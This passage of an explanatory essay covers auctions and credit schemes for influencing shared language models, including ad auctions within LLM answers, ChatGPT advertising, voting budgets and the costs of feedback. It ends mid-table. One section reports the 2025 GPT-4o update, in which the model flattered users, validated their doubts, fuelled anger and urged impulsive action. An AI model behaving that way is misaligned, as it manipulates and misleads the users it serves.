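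Some advertisers instead want as much value as possible at a fixed rate of return. A simple bid is best for them, whatever the others do. For example, an advertiser that wants 2 dollars of value for every dollar spent should bid half of what a click is worth to it.

In a simulation with 100 real ads, revenue per query was 171 with the trained model, compared with 107 for the best earlier method and 70 for the same model before training. The trained model also inserted fewer ads, 2.4 per answer compared with 3.3 and 4.4 for the other two. But the users and their clicks were simulated by another language model. Zhao and colleagues found that its clicks matched human judgements well above chance, which is a fairly weak standard for a system that learns from clicks.

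### Auctions that keep the answer's quality

Han and Dai's system writes an answer in segments, such as sentences, and for each segment it chooses between the ads and ordinary content, such as a Wikipedia page. Advertisers again bid per click. An ad is eligible only if its bid multiplied by its relevance is at least as high as the value placed on the ordinary content. Each advertiser therefore has its own minimum bid, which is higher when its ad is less relevant.

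In their main example, a user asks what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. The ordinary content has a relevance of 0.80, which their formula converts into a value of about 1.67.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Minimum bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay | 3 | 0.67 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| SunWing | 3 | 0.62 | 1.86 | 2.70 |
| WanderBite | 2 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 2.74 |
| NovaSkin | 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 3.41 |
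| GridPower | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 2.84 |

Only the first two qualify. The system then draws one source at random, giving more relevant content and higher bids a better chance. For the first sentence, the chances are about 35 per cent for TropicStay, 30 per cent for SunWing and 35 per cent for no ad. Han and Dai derive the charge that makes honest bidding optimal, and use VCG payments for a version that places several ads at once. Both proofs assume that click rates are proportional to relevance.

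Over 100 trials, the answers stayed closer to the ad-free version than did those from an earlier auction that put an ad in every sentence. Revenue per ad rose from 1.13 to 1.64, but there were fewer ads, so revenue per answer rose only slightly, from about 3.4 to 3.5. In the two other versions that Han and Dai compared, revenue per answer fell, from about 3.2 to 2.7 and from 2.6 to 2.1. On these figures, a provider that protects its answers this way should usually expect to lose some income.

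### The Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction

*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to influence over each token but adds the incentives that the token auction lacked. At each step, every advertiser reports how much it would value the rest of the answer after each possible next token. The system converts each advertiser's reports into a probability distribution over next tokens. It then picks an advertiser at random according to a set of weights and draws the token from that advertiser's distribution.

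The system then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose an airline and a hotel each have a weight of 50 per cent, and the next token is "flight", which had a probability of 60 per cent in the airline's distribution and 20 per cent in the hotel's. The airline's weight rises to 75 per cent and the hotel's falls to 25 per cent. When the answer is complete, the system draws one winner at random, using the final weights as probabilities, and only the winner pays and has its link shown.

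An advertiser in such an auction might report honestly at first and start lying once the text favours it. To prevent this, the system records the value each advertiser has reported for the answer so far, and rejects later reports that contradict the record. Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then optimal at every token. They also prove that total value, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the original model, is within $\beta \log n$ of the maximum for $n$ advertisers. With three advertisers, the loss is at most $1.1\beta$.

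Advertisers could not compute such reports for every token, so in practice the platform estimates the reports from advertising data and submits them for the advertisers. The theorem's guarantee to advertisers then holds only if the estimates are right, and the platform has a financial stake in them because it also collects the payments.

On questions about workouts, holidays and cars, with three advertisers each, the auction earned revenue of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the best alternative. Its response quality score, 66.5, was level with the best alternative. The original model's unaltered answers scored only about 53, but this is weak evidence that ads improved the answers. The score includes how natural and accurate the ads are, so an answer probably loses marks just for having no ad.

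### When a dollar matters less to one group

All these rules assume quasilinear utility. Sun and colleagues also assume that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone, because they scale every group's rewards in the same way and then subtract the charge. Suppose the cancer centre is rich, and a dollar matters half as much to it as the model assumes. Its best policy is then to report its true preferences but twice its true size. Long answers rise from 21 to 81 per cent of the total, and the emergency hospital's value falls from 0.69 to 0.23. The centre's charge rises to 0.725, but the centre values that money at only 0.363, so it comes out ahead.

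If the provider checks the headcount, the centre can't do this, but it now gains by lying about its preferences. Claiming that short answers are worthless raises its net payoff from 0.434 to 0.451. So the provider must either let a rich group buy extra weight or accept that the group will lie. The provider could correct for wealth if it knew how much a dollar mattered to each group, but groups would have an incentive to misreport that too.

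A defender of charging can reply that willingness to pay is at least some evidence of how much people care, which a vote doesn't measure. It may be good evidence when groups have similar wealth, which the hospital and the clinic in the earlier example did not.

The problem gets worse when the value of a dollar to a group changes as the group spends. Suppose the clinic from that example, which has 10 thousand dollars, wants its way on two separate features of the model. It would pay up to 3.93 thousand for the first. If it is charged 1 thousand for that feature, it would then pay up to 3.54 thousand for the second, but if it is charged 3.9 thousand, it would pay only up to 2.40 thousand. The clinic's honest report about the second feature therefore depends on its charge for the first, which depends on what the other groups report.

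*Efficient multiunit auctions for normal goods* (Baisa, 2020) studies this problem in auctions of several identical items. When bidders would pay more if they were richer, the VCG auction no longer reliably produces honest bids or efficient outcomes. Baisa finds another auction that achieves both for two bidders, provided a single private number describes each bidder's demand. When describing a bidder's demand takes more than one private number, Baisa proves that in general no auction can be strategyproof, Pareto efficient and safe to join without the seller sometimes losing money.

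A shared model isn't a set of identical items, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. But a group's preferences over thousands of responses do take more than a single number to describe. The problem is smallest when charges are small compared with a group's wealth. Companies that know their profit per click probably come close enough to quasilinear utility, unless they hit their advertising budgets, which Han and Dai leave to future work.

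### Buyers who are not the users

Advertisers pay for an answer that somebody else will read, unlike the hospitals in Sun and colleagues' scheme, which pay for a model they will use themselves. Like the patients in the jargon example, the reader doesn't bid, so an efficient auction can still produce a misleading answer.

The designers usually respond by including the user's interests in the objective. LLM-Auction represents those interests only through the click rate, a limit on the number of ads and a penalty for departing from the original model. The click rate is an imperfect measure because a user may well click on an ad and regret it. Zhao and colleagues leave rewards for trust and safety to later work.

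Han and Dai go further by giving ordinary content a value of its own, but the platform sets that value. In the Hawaii example, they multiply a measure of relevance by 2. If they had multiplied it by 1, the restaurant guide WanderBite and the skin-care brand NovaSkin would both have qualified. A platform short of money could lower the multiplier without telling anyone.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

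OpenAI sells advertising space next to ChatGPT's answers but promises that advertisers cannot buy influence over them. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, lists "answer independence" among its principles, meaning that ads do not influence answers and are always separate and labelled. The first test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan.

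ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 20,000 advertisers for late August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and put the number of countries with ads at 89. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads.

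OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction in which advertisers bid for views or clicks, and recommends a starting bid of 3 to 5 dollars per click. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance, and the highest product wins. A bid of 4 dollars for an ad with a relevance of 0.8 beats a bid of 5 dollars for one with a relevance of 0.5. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead, which here is 3.13 dollars. If relevance is the chance of a click and there is one space to fill, this is the VCG payment. OpenAI may therefore already use this kind of charge at a very large scale to sell space below the answer.

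Ads in ChatGPT run on different systems from the chat model, and OpenAI says advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses. Outside partners help advertisers set bids, but OpenAI says its own system makes every decision about which ads to show. That system does read the conversation. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns and runs the auctions. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and ads are not allowed near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

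Outsiders can check whether an ad is labeled and sits below the answer. AI Beat (2026) reports on a technical analysis that traced the ads from a web browser and found that they arrive in the same data stream as the answer, between the model's tokens. This finding neither contradicts nor confirms the separation OpenAI describes, because two separate systems can send their output through one channel, and a browser shows what arrives but not how OpenAI produced it.

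A better test would be to ask the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads, and count how often the answers favour companies that advertise. This could show whether answers change when an ad is about to appear below them, but it couldn't detect influence through training, because both kinds of account could be using the same trained model. Only someone with access to OpenAI's training data and reward models could rule out influence through training.

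Even if advertisers never influence an answer, advertising gives OpenAI a reason to prefer some conversations over others, because ads can appear in a chat about kitchen equipment but not in one about depression. A model that steered people towards shopping would earn OpenAI more without favouring any particular seller. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. This addresses part of the worry, but outsiders can't easily check that either.

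Other companies have placed ads similarly. Zhao and colleagues cite announcements by Google in 2023 and by Microsoft and Perplexity in 2024, and describe the industry's usual format as a fixed space attached to the answer. They think this format wastes what language models can do. OpenAI's revenue therefore shows that companies will pay to appear beside an answer, but not how an auction for the answer itself would work with real users. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, while keeping to its principles.

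## Budgets of credits in place of money

Charging makes exaggeration expensive, but it gives rich groups more influence. A provider could instead issue every group the same number of credits, worth nothing outside the scheme, and let the groups spend them on the training decisions they care about. Economists call such credits an artificial currency. A group that spends more credits on one decision has fewer left for others, which discourages exaggeration without charging money.

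Organisations already use budgets of credits in place of money. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026) gives the example of Feeding America, which auctions truckloads of donated food to food banks for a currency called "shares". Business schools have students bid points for places on popular courses. Unlike a truckload of food, which goes to one food bank, the behaviour of a shared model affects everyone who uses it.

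### Three groups and two decisions

Suppose three groups each have 10 credits to spend on two training decisions. In each decision, the option that receives more credits wins, and ties go to Y.

| | Groups 1 and 2 each gain from X | Group 3 gains from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Decision 2 | 9 | 2 |

Majority voting picks X both times, for a total surplus of 22. If each group instead spends all 10 of its credits on the decision it cares about most, Y wins the first decision by 10 to 0 and X wins the second by 20 to 0, for a total of 27. No group can do better by changing only its own spending. If group 1 moved its credits to the first decision, it would only tie with group 3, and group 3 can't beat 20 credits on the second.

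Groups 1 and 2 can overturn this outcome by coordinating. If each spends 6 credits on the first decision and 4 on the second, X wins the first 12 to 10 and the second 8 to 0. Groups 1 and 2 then get 11 each instead of 9, group 3 gets nothing, and the total is back to 22. The truthful equilibria of a menu auction are not vulnerable to such agreements. The agreement here is risky because group 3 could anticipate it, put all its credits on the second decision, and win 10 to 8. Groups 1 and 2 would then get 2 each, and the total would be only 6.

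The tie rule matters too. If a coin toss settled ties, group 1 could move its credits to the first decision and get X half the time, while group 2's credits alone would still win the second. Group 1's expected gain would rise from 9 to 10. So even with credits, a group may leave others to spend their credits on what it wants.

### Quotas on strong claims

Agreements like this lose their value when there are many decisions instead of two. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proves this for a scheme that limits how often each person may claim each preference.

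In their example, two people make a yes-or-no decision. Each person is either for or against, with a stake of 1 or 2, and these four combinations are equally likely. If the two disagree, the one with the larger stake should win. When there is only one decision, both would claim a stake of 2, so the designer can do no better than a vote with a coin toss for ties. This gives the wrong result in one out of eight decisions on average.

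When 100 such decisions are linked, each person must claim a strong "yes" on exactly 25 of them, a weak "yes" on 25, a weak "no" on 25 and a strong "no" on 25. The designer treats every claim as true. People then get their way seven times in eight when they make a strong claim and five times in eight when they make a weak one. For someone with a stake of 2 on one decision and 1 on another, honest claims are worth about 2.4 on average, while swapping the two claims is worth about 2.1.

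The theorem covers any collective decision, as long as the rule the designer wants to imitate is Pareto efficient on average. As the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium gives each person close to what they would get if everyone were honest. Someone who is as honest as the quotas allow gets about that much whatever the others do, and the most any coalition can gain approaches zero. The proof doesn't require transferable utility or any way to compare one person's utility with another's.

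Quotas can even achieve outcomes that payments cannot. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them. Even if they can pay each other, no scheme that both would willingly join makes them trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. Linking enough such trades with a quota gets as close to that outcome as the designer likes.

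Real preferences rarely fit the quotas exactly. A person with 30 strong "yes" cases and a quota of 25 has to misreport five of them. With $K$ decisions, the share a person has to misreport is on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling the number of decisions roughly halves it. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the original definition of truthfulness but confirmed that this share vanishes as the number of decisions grows.

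The assumptions are harder to meet, because the designer has to know how often each person holds each preference, and preferences must be independent across people and across decisions. When there are three or more people, the designer also checks for collusion. If some people's claims match another's more than chance would explain, the designer replaces them with random claims. Hospitals that want the same things would fail this check even if they reported honestly.

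### Storable votes and quadratic votes

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposed a simpler scheme for committees such as the governing council of the European Central Bank. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can save it for later. Suppose there are two members and two meetings, and the strength of each member's preference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A member should then vote at the first meeting if their preference has a strength of at least one half, and otherwise save the vote. Casella's formulas imply that, measured as the gain over a random choice, the members get 84 per cent of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 75 per cent under ordinary voting.

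Casella proved that two members always gain from storing votes over two meetings, but three or five members do not. A member who saved a vote will use it at the last meeting even on a matter they care little about, and can block a majority that cares more. Storing votes works better over a longer series of meetings and when preferences are less polarised.

People seem to cope well with these schemes in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) found that subjects cast more votes when they cared more. Their strategies differed from the equilibrium ones, but efficiency was very close to the prediction. In *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005), minorities won occasionally, mostly when they cared a lot and the majority cared little. Total efficiency either fell slightly or rose. These results are more encouraging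 than those of Kirchsteiger and Prat's experiment with menu auctions, in which players hardly ever reached the truthful equilibrium.

Under quadratic voting, a voter spends $v^2$ credits to cast $v$ votes on a decision. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes a version that Posner and Stephanopoulos suggested in 2017 to keep real money out of elections. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spread over several referendums. With 100 credits, a voter can buy 10 votes on one referendum, or 8 on one and 6 on another. Each extra vote on a referendum takes more credits than the last, which discourages voters from putting everything on one issue. If a vote is equally likely to be decisive in every referendum, voters do best by buying votes on each in proportion to how much they care about it.

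In the three-group example, proportional buying gives group 3 about 3.1 votes on the first decision and 0.7 on the second, while groups 1 and 2 each get about 0.7 on the first and 3.1 on the second. Y wins the first decision by 3.1 to 1.4 and X wins the second by 6.2 to 0.7, so the total is 27 without a tie rule. But if the groups knew one another's plans, group 1 could spend 6 credits on the first decision and 4 on the second, and X would win both. Quadratic voting is therefore better suited to a large electorate, where nobody knows which vote will matter, than to three hospitals.

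### Turning charges into credits

*From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) gives two general ways to convert a one-off mechanism with payments into a repeated one with credits. As the number of rounds grows, both the gains from misreporting and the losses in performance approach zero. A provider could, for instance, calculate VCG payments for each decision and deduct them from the groups' credit budgets.

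The difficulty is deciding how many credits to issue. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that each budget depends on what the participant would be expected to pay over the whole series, so the designer must know in advance how strongly everyone tends to feel. If the provider asked the groups, each would have a reason to overstate its needs. The paper's alternative is to audit some claims afterwards, at a cost. That could work for a claim about how much computing time a project used, but a taste for long answers seems hard to audit.

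When each item goes to a single participant, the designer does not need this knowledge. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, showed that a participant in a repeated credit auction can secure half of its ideal utility, whatever the others do. Its ideal utility is the most it could get if it chose which items made up its fair share.

### Sharing a telescope

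A shared model is more like a public good, which many people can use at once. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated decisions about such goods. Its example is a telescope whose data several research teams can use.

Suppose the telescope can run on 500 of the next 1,000 nights and five teams have equal shares. Each team gets 100 credits, and each night of use costs one credit in total. Every night the teams report what the data would be worth to them. A mechanism designed for money then determines whether the telescope runs, which teams get the data, and how many credits each team pays. Because the payments always cover the cost, the teams can't buy more than 500 nights. The designer doesn't need to know how the teams' values are distributed, and those values may be correlated.

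Reporting true values makes little sense here, since leftover credits are worthless. A team that never values a night at more than half a credit could never fund one alone and would end up with unspent credits. Onyeze and colleagues therefore study value-scaling strategies, in which a team divides each true value by a constant $\beta_i$, chosen so that its credits last exactly until the end. An automated bidder could do this for the team. If the underlying mechanism is strategyproof with money, and the other teams scale their values in this way, no other strategy does noticeably better.

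Onyeze and colleagues test whether the outcome is in the core, because the teams' values have no common unit in which to add them up. An outcome is in the core if no group of teams could take its combined share of the nights, choose them differently, and make every member better off. Any two of the five teams, for example, have a combined share of 200 nights. In the approximate core, a group might still be able to do this, but it can't raise every member's utility by more than a factor of $1+\gamma$, apart from a small error that vanishes over time.

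The size of $\gamma$ depends on the mechanism. One strategyproof option, the Moulin mechanism, finds the largest set of teams that are all willing to split the cost equally. If three teams report 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the first two pay half a credit each and the third gets no data, although including it would cost nothing. If they report 0.9, 0.45 and 0.3, the telescope stays off even though the reports add up to 1.65, because no team will pay the full credit, no two will pay half each, and the three won't all pay a third.

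On a single night, the loss from such failures is at most $H_n - 1$ credits, where

$$H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

and $n$ is the number of teams. Onyeze and colleagues proved that this becomes the bound for the whole series: $\gamma$ is at most $H_n - 1$. A group that objects can therefore improve every member's utility by a factor of at most $H_n$, which is 1.83 for three teams, 2.93 for ten and about 14 for a million.

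The bound is tight for this mechanism. Suppose that on half of the nights, which we can call shared nights, three teams value the data at just below 1, 1/2 and 1/3, in random order. On each of the other nights, only one team values the data, at 1. The mechanism never runs the telescope on the shared nights, so the teams spend all their credits on nights that help one team at a time. If they used the shared nights instead, each night would bring a total value of nearly 1.83, and every team would get nearly 1.83 times as much value.

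No other strategyproof mechanism can do better than $H_n - 1$ if it treats equal reports equally, always serves a team that would pay the whole cost, and collects exactly the cost. If a mechanism may collect more than the cost, the proven limit is only $H_n/16 - 1$. This is negative for fewer than about five million participants, so a much better mechanism may exist for small groups.

The provider could also require everyone to use automated bidders that only scale values. Splitting the cost in proportion to the reported values then leads to an outcome in the core, with $\gamma$ equal to zero. Without that restriction, a team could report a low value whenever it expected the others to cover the cost.

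All this applies to what Onyeze and colleagues call a focal equilibrium, in which everyone's credits last to the end. There can be other equilibria. If the other teams spend their credits too fast, a team may do best to spend fast too, because later it would have nobody to share costs with.

### What credits cannot show

Credits show which decisions a group cares about most, but not whether it cares more than other groups do. Suppose group 3's gains in the two-decision example were 900 and 200 instead of 9 and 2. It would still have 10 credits and do best to spend them on the first decision. The total would be 918, whereas choosing Y on both decisions would have produced 1,100.

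Cai and colleagues measure the loss from this limitation when the goods are private. In their proportional credit mechanism, each buyer spreads a budget of credits over several items after learning what the items are worth. A buyer's probability of winning an item equals its share of the credits on that item, apart from a tiny fixed amount that ensures an equilibrium exists. If an item attracts 8 credits in total, a buyer who put 6 on it wins it about three times in four.

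They compare this with selling each item separately in exchange for something nobody receives, such as time spent in a queue. Waiting reveals how much people want an item, but the time is lost. In each case, the better of the two methods achieves, after subtracting what people waste, at least 1/3.80 of the largest possible surplus. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, the fraction is close to a third. The guarantee for credits holds in every equilibrium, unlike the one for the telescope.

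Neither method is reliable alone. Suppose 100 buyers compete for a single item, and each values it at 100 with probability 1 per cent and at 1 otherwise. Buyers have nothing else to spend their credits on, so they all offer their full budgets, and the winner's expected value is below 2. A wasteful charge of 1 for anyone who claims the high value would raise the expected surplus to about 63. Free scores had the same problem with a single decision, because a budget discourages exaggeration only if the credits have another use.

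Credits work better when each participant's overall stake is fairly steady and only its priorities change. This may be true of hospitals of similar size that use a model every day. It is less true of a group that rarely needs the model but needs it for something vital.

### Shared and personalised models

The results for the telescope depend on being able to exclude teams from the data. A team that reports too low a value may lose access, which gives it a reason to report more. If every team gets the data no matter who pays for it, teams can understate their values without risking their access, and even payments in real money can't prevent arbitrarily large losses. Similarly, a single model trained to give long answers gives them to every user, including those who spent no credits on them.

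Even with exclusion, the two cases would differ, because Onyeze and colleagues assume that access never harms anyone. A team with no interest in a night's data can ignore it, but an emergency hospital can't ignore a model that puts the dose in the fourth paragraph. Quotas, storable votes and quadratic votes avoid both problems because they apply to decisions that bind everyone and that some participants dislike. However, their guarantees depend more on the conditions described earlier, such as independent preferences or a large electorate.

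A provider that personalises its model can exclude people from particular features. Suppose it has the staff to build 20 new features this year, such as summaries of trial evidence or automatic dose checks, and can switch each one on for some hospitals and off for others. This is similar to the telescope example, because each feature takes staff time to build, can benefit several hospitals, and can be left off for those that don't want it. Credits could help decide which features to build. But if personalisation took so little work that every hospital could have exactly the model it wanted, hospitals would have nothing to bid for.

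*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows another way personalisation helps, in a setting without credits or ratings. Several AI providers, each with its own aims, compete for users by committing to policies for how their models will talk. A drug company, for example, might offer doctors a model hoping to sell its own drugs. A provider with a personalised policy can treat each user differently, while one with an anonymous policy must treat all users alike, as with a model that anyone can download.

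The main condition is that each user's interests are roughly a weighted sum of what the providers want from that user, with no negative weights, so no single provider has to share the user's aims. When providers personalise their policies for each user, every user then does about as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. If a user were doing worse, some provider could gain by offering that user something better without changing what it offers anyone else.

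With anonymous policies, the same condition isn't enough. In one example from Collina and colleagues, two users both want to know a fact that two providers know. Provider 1 gains a little if user 1 acts on the truth, but gains more if user 2 gives up and does nothing. Provider 2 has the opposite preferences. Whatever a provider tells one user it also tells the other, so in one equilibrium both providers reveal nothing. To rule out such results, Collina and colleagues need a stronger condition, that each provider's aims are a weighted sum of the users' interests, and some further assumptions about the conversation.

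They tested both conditions on survey opinions, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The weaker condition held approximately, and the fit improved as they added providers. Errors under the stronger condition were about 40 per cent larger. Competition matters for these results because a monopolist's personalised model could leave users worse off. Earlier work found that private messages let a single sender of information exploit each receiver separately.

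### Budgets for ratings

A provider could apply a quota to ratings quite easily. Some interfaces already ask raters how much better one response is than the other, and the provider could let each rater give the top score on only 10 comparisons out of 100. It would then have to use the scores in training, which developers generally don't do now. It would also have to limit how many comparisons each rater submits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that contributors can also influence the result through which comparisons they provide.

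However, 100 comparisons may not amount to 100 separate decisions. If the cancer centre wants long answers to every prompt, it expresses one preference 100 times, and it can spread its strong claims over any of the prompts with much the same effect. Training also generalises, so a rating on one prompt changes the answers to others. Unlike the candidates in an election, which are fixed and distinct, a model's possible outputs form a vast, connected space, and the model changes as the data comes in. Budgets would probably work better for choices that the provider can keep separate, such as tone, length, the use of sources and when to refuse.

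No well-known trial has tested rating budgets for training a language model, though a small or private one could easily have gone unnoticed. The laboratory results on storable votes suggest that people would understand rating budgets. A useful trial would let several organisations with real and different needs share a model, give some of them budgets and others unlimited ratings, and measure separately how much each decision mattered to them.

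## Does feedback do what a payment does?

The efficiency proofs require that a payment leaves the principal with less and the agent with more. They also require that the principal can promise different amounts for different actions, and keep the money if the agent does something else. Feedback takes many forms, from a thumbs-up to a licensed archive of news articles, and most lack at least one of these properties.

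### What a rating costs the rater

Pressing the thumbs-up button takes a second, whether the user is mildly pleased or badly needs more answers like it.

Comparing two long answers carefully takes work. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a live listing on the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour for AI training work in December 2026. At that rate, if a careful comparison takes a minute, it uses about 83 cents' worth of someone's time.

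A group can seek more influence by submitting more comparisons, but this does raise its costs. Suppose the emergency hospital submits 100 comparisons that all favour short answers, and the cancer centre's comparisons all favour long ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, the lead for long answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the cancer centre's comparisons to the hospital's. The cancer centre needs 272 comparisons for a lead of one point, 739 for two points and 2,009 for three. At a minute each, that is about $230, $620 and $1,670 of staff time. Each extra point costs more than the last, much as extra votes do under quadratic voting.

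But the cancer centre spends this time whatever the provider decides, whereas a losing bidder in a menu auction keeps its money. If the emergency hospital responds with 2,009 comparisons of its own, the lead falls back to zero, and each hospital has spent about 33 hours on ratings that cancel out.

Dishonest ratings also take no more effort than honest ones, and probably less, since a rater who always picks the longer answer doesn't have to read either. Software can reduce the effort further. Citing 404 Media, Schwartz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that trainers who rate answers for OpenAI used AI to cheat.

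Users also give up some privacy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. This loss can matter much more than the second spent clicking, depending on what the user talked about. Someone who asks about a divorce risks more than someone who asks for a pasta recipe, but has no more influence over the model.

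A user can also stop using the model in protest. This is hardest for the people who rely on it most, so the first to leave may be those with the least at stake. A hospital that relies on the model for its discharge notes might strongly object to a change and still keep using the model.

### When giving costs nothing

Boultzis shows why the theory requires bids to lower the bidder's utility. A truthful schedule consists of payments that reduce the principal's utility to a chosen level. If bids are free, no bid of any size does that, so no truthful schedule exists.

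The efficiency proof also requires what Boultzis calls a conflict of interests. For any action, no change in the bids can benefit the agent without hurting a principal, or benefit a principal without hurting the agent. Free ratings violate this condition if the reward counts as the agent's gain. Raters could always give more reward without losing anything, so an outcome would be efficient only if every rater had already given the maximum.

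Careful feedback raises a different problem, because it often helps other users. When a doctor marks a dose as wrong, everyone who later asks about that drug may benefit. The efficiency result still holds if such side effects are small. When all users are alike, Boultzis counts side effects as small if one user's bid does less good to all the others together than it costs that user. Suppose a rating costs the doctor 83 cents and is worth a thousandth of a cent to each of a million other people, or 10 dollars in total. The efficiency result is then no longer guaranteed. Each user may leave the rating to somebody else, as in the example where both principals end up bidding nothing.

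Economists have suggested letting each principal's bid depend on the others' bidding schedules, so that a principal can promise to contribute only if the rest do. Two hospitals could write that promise into a contract, but it is hard to see how a billion ChatGPT users could do the same.

### What a reward does to a model

A model in training looks a lot like the agent in a menu auction. In the RLHF objective, the reward corresponds to the payments, and the penalty for departing from the starting model corresponds to the agent's own dislike of the action.

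Feedback stops resembling payment once training ends. A legislator who takes money to support a tariff may still dislike tariffs, and may vote against the next one if the money stops. A model that RLHF has trained to write long answers keeps writing them after the developer has switched the reward model off, without further feedback from the cancer centre. In this respect, feedback is closer to electing a different legislator than to paying the current one.

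The reward doesn't compensate anyone either. In a menu auction, one principal's offer for a compromise reduces what the others need to pay to get it. If the emergency hospital rates medium answers highly, the cancer centre gets a model further from the one it wanted, with no saving or other compensation.

Treating the developer as the agent doesn't make feedback equivalent to a payment, even though the developer has stable interests and pays large sums for preference data. The developer values the data mainly as information about what people want, so an accurate report that a hospital prefers long answers is worth about as much to it as an accurate report that the hospital prefers short ones. Unlike a contribution, the data doesn't compensate the developer for making a choice it would rather not make.

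### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

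OpenAI's tests mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though no pre-launch evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, completing the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default couldn't suit all of them.

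This is the best real example of free ratings helping to change a shared model, but it doesn't much resemble a menu auction. In a menu auction, a lobby has to offer a legislator enough to outweigh his distaste for what it wants. The users who pressed thumbs-up didn't outbid anyone; OpenAI decided to count their clicks, and by its own account this helped to weaken the signal that discouraged flattery.

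The case is limited evidence. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. There is also no sign that users were trying to manipulate the model, and they may have just rewarded answers that pleased them.

Charging for influence might not have helped, because people who enjoy flattery may pay for it. A price measures how much someone wants an answer now, and they may feel differently about it in a month.

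### Notional payments between objectives

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies common agency directly to language models. In its method, CAGE, the principals are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each objective has a reward model that scores the possible next tokens, and the user decides how much weight each objective gets. CAGE adjusts the language model's probabilities as it generates text, without changing the model itself.

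For every candidate token $i$, a program chooses an incentive $y_{ji}$ on behalf of each objective $j$. It can be anything from zero up to the weighted score $w_j q_{ji}$. CAGE then adjusts the probabilities by the same rule as in RLHF, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. It multiplies each token's original probability by $e^{Y_i/\tau}$, where $Y_i$ is the total incentive on the token, and rescales to get the new probability $\pi_i$. For each objective, the program chooses the incentives that maximise

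$$u_j = \sum_i \pi_i \left(w_j q_{ji} - y_{ji}\right)$$

Ordinary feedback lacks this subtraction, which counts each incentive against the objective that offers it, just as a payment reduces what a lobby has left. The program works out each objective's best reply to the others, repeats this until the incentives stop changing, and then moves on to the next token.

A case with two tokens shows how this differs from adding up the rewards. Suppose both tokens start with a probability of 0.5 and $\tau$ is 1. Two principals each value token 1 at 3 and token 2 at nothing. Let $p$ be the new probability of token 1 and $y$ the incentive that each principal offers for it. A principal's payoff is $p(3-y)$. If it raises its offer slightly, token 1 becomes more likely, but the principal also pays more whenever token 1 comes up. The two effects balance when

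$$(1-p)(3-y) = 1$$

Because the offers add up to $2y$, $p$ is also $e^{2y}/(1+e^{2y})$. Solving the two equations gives $y \approx 0.27$ and $p \approx 0.63$.

| How the incentive is set | Total incentive on token 1 | Probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 0 | 0.500 |
| One principal, alone | 0.44 | 0.609 |
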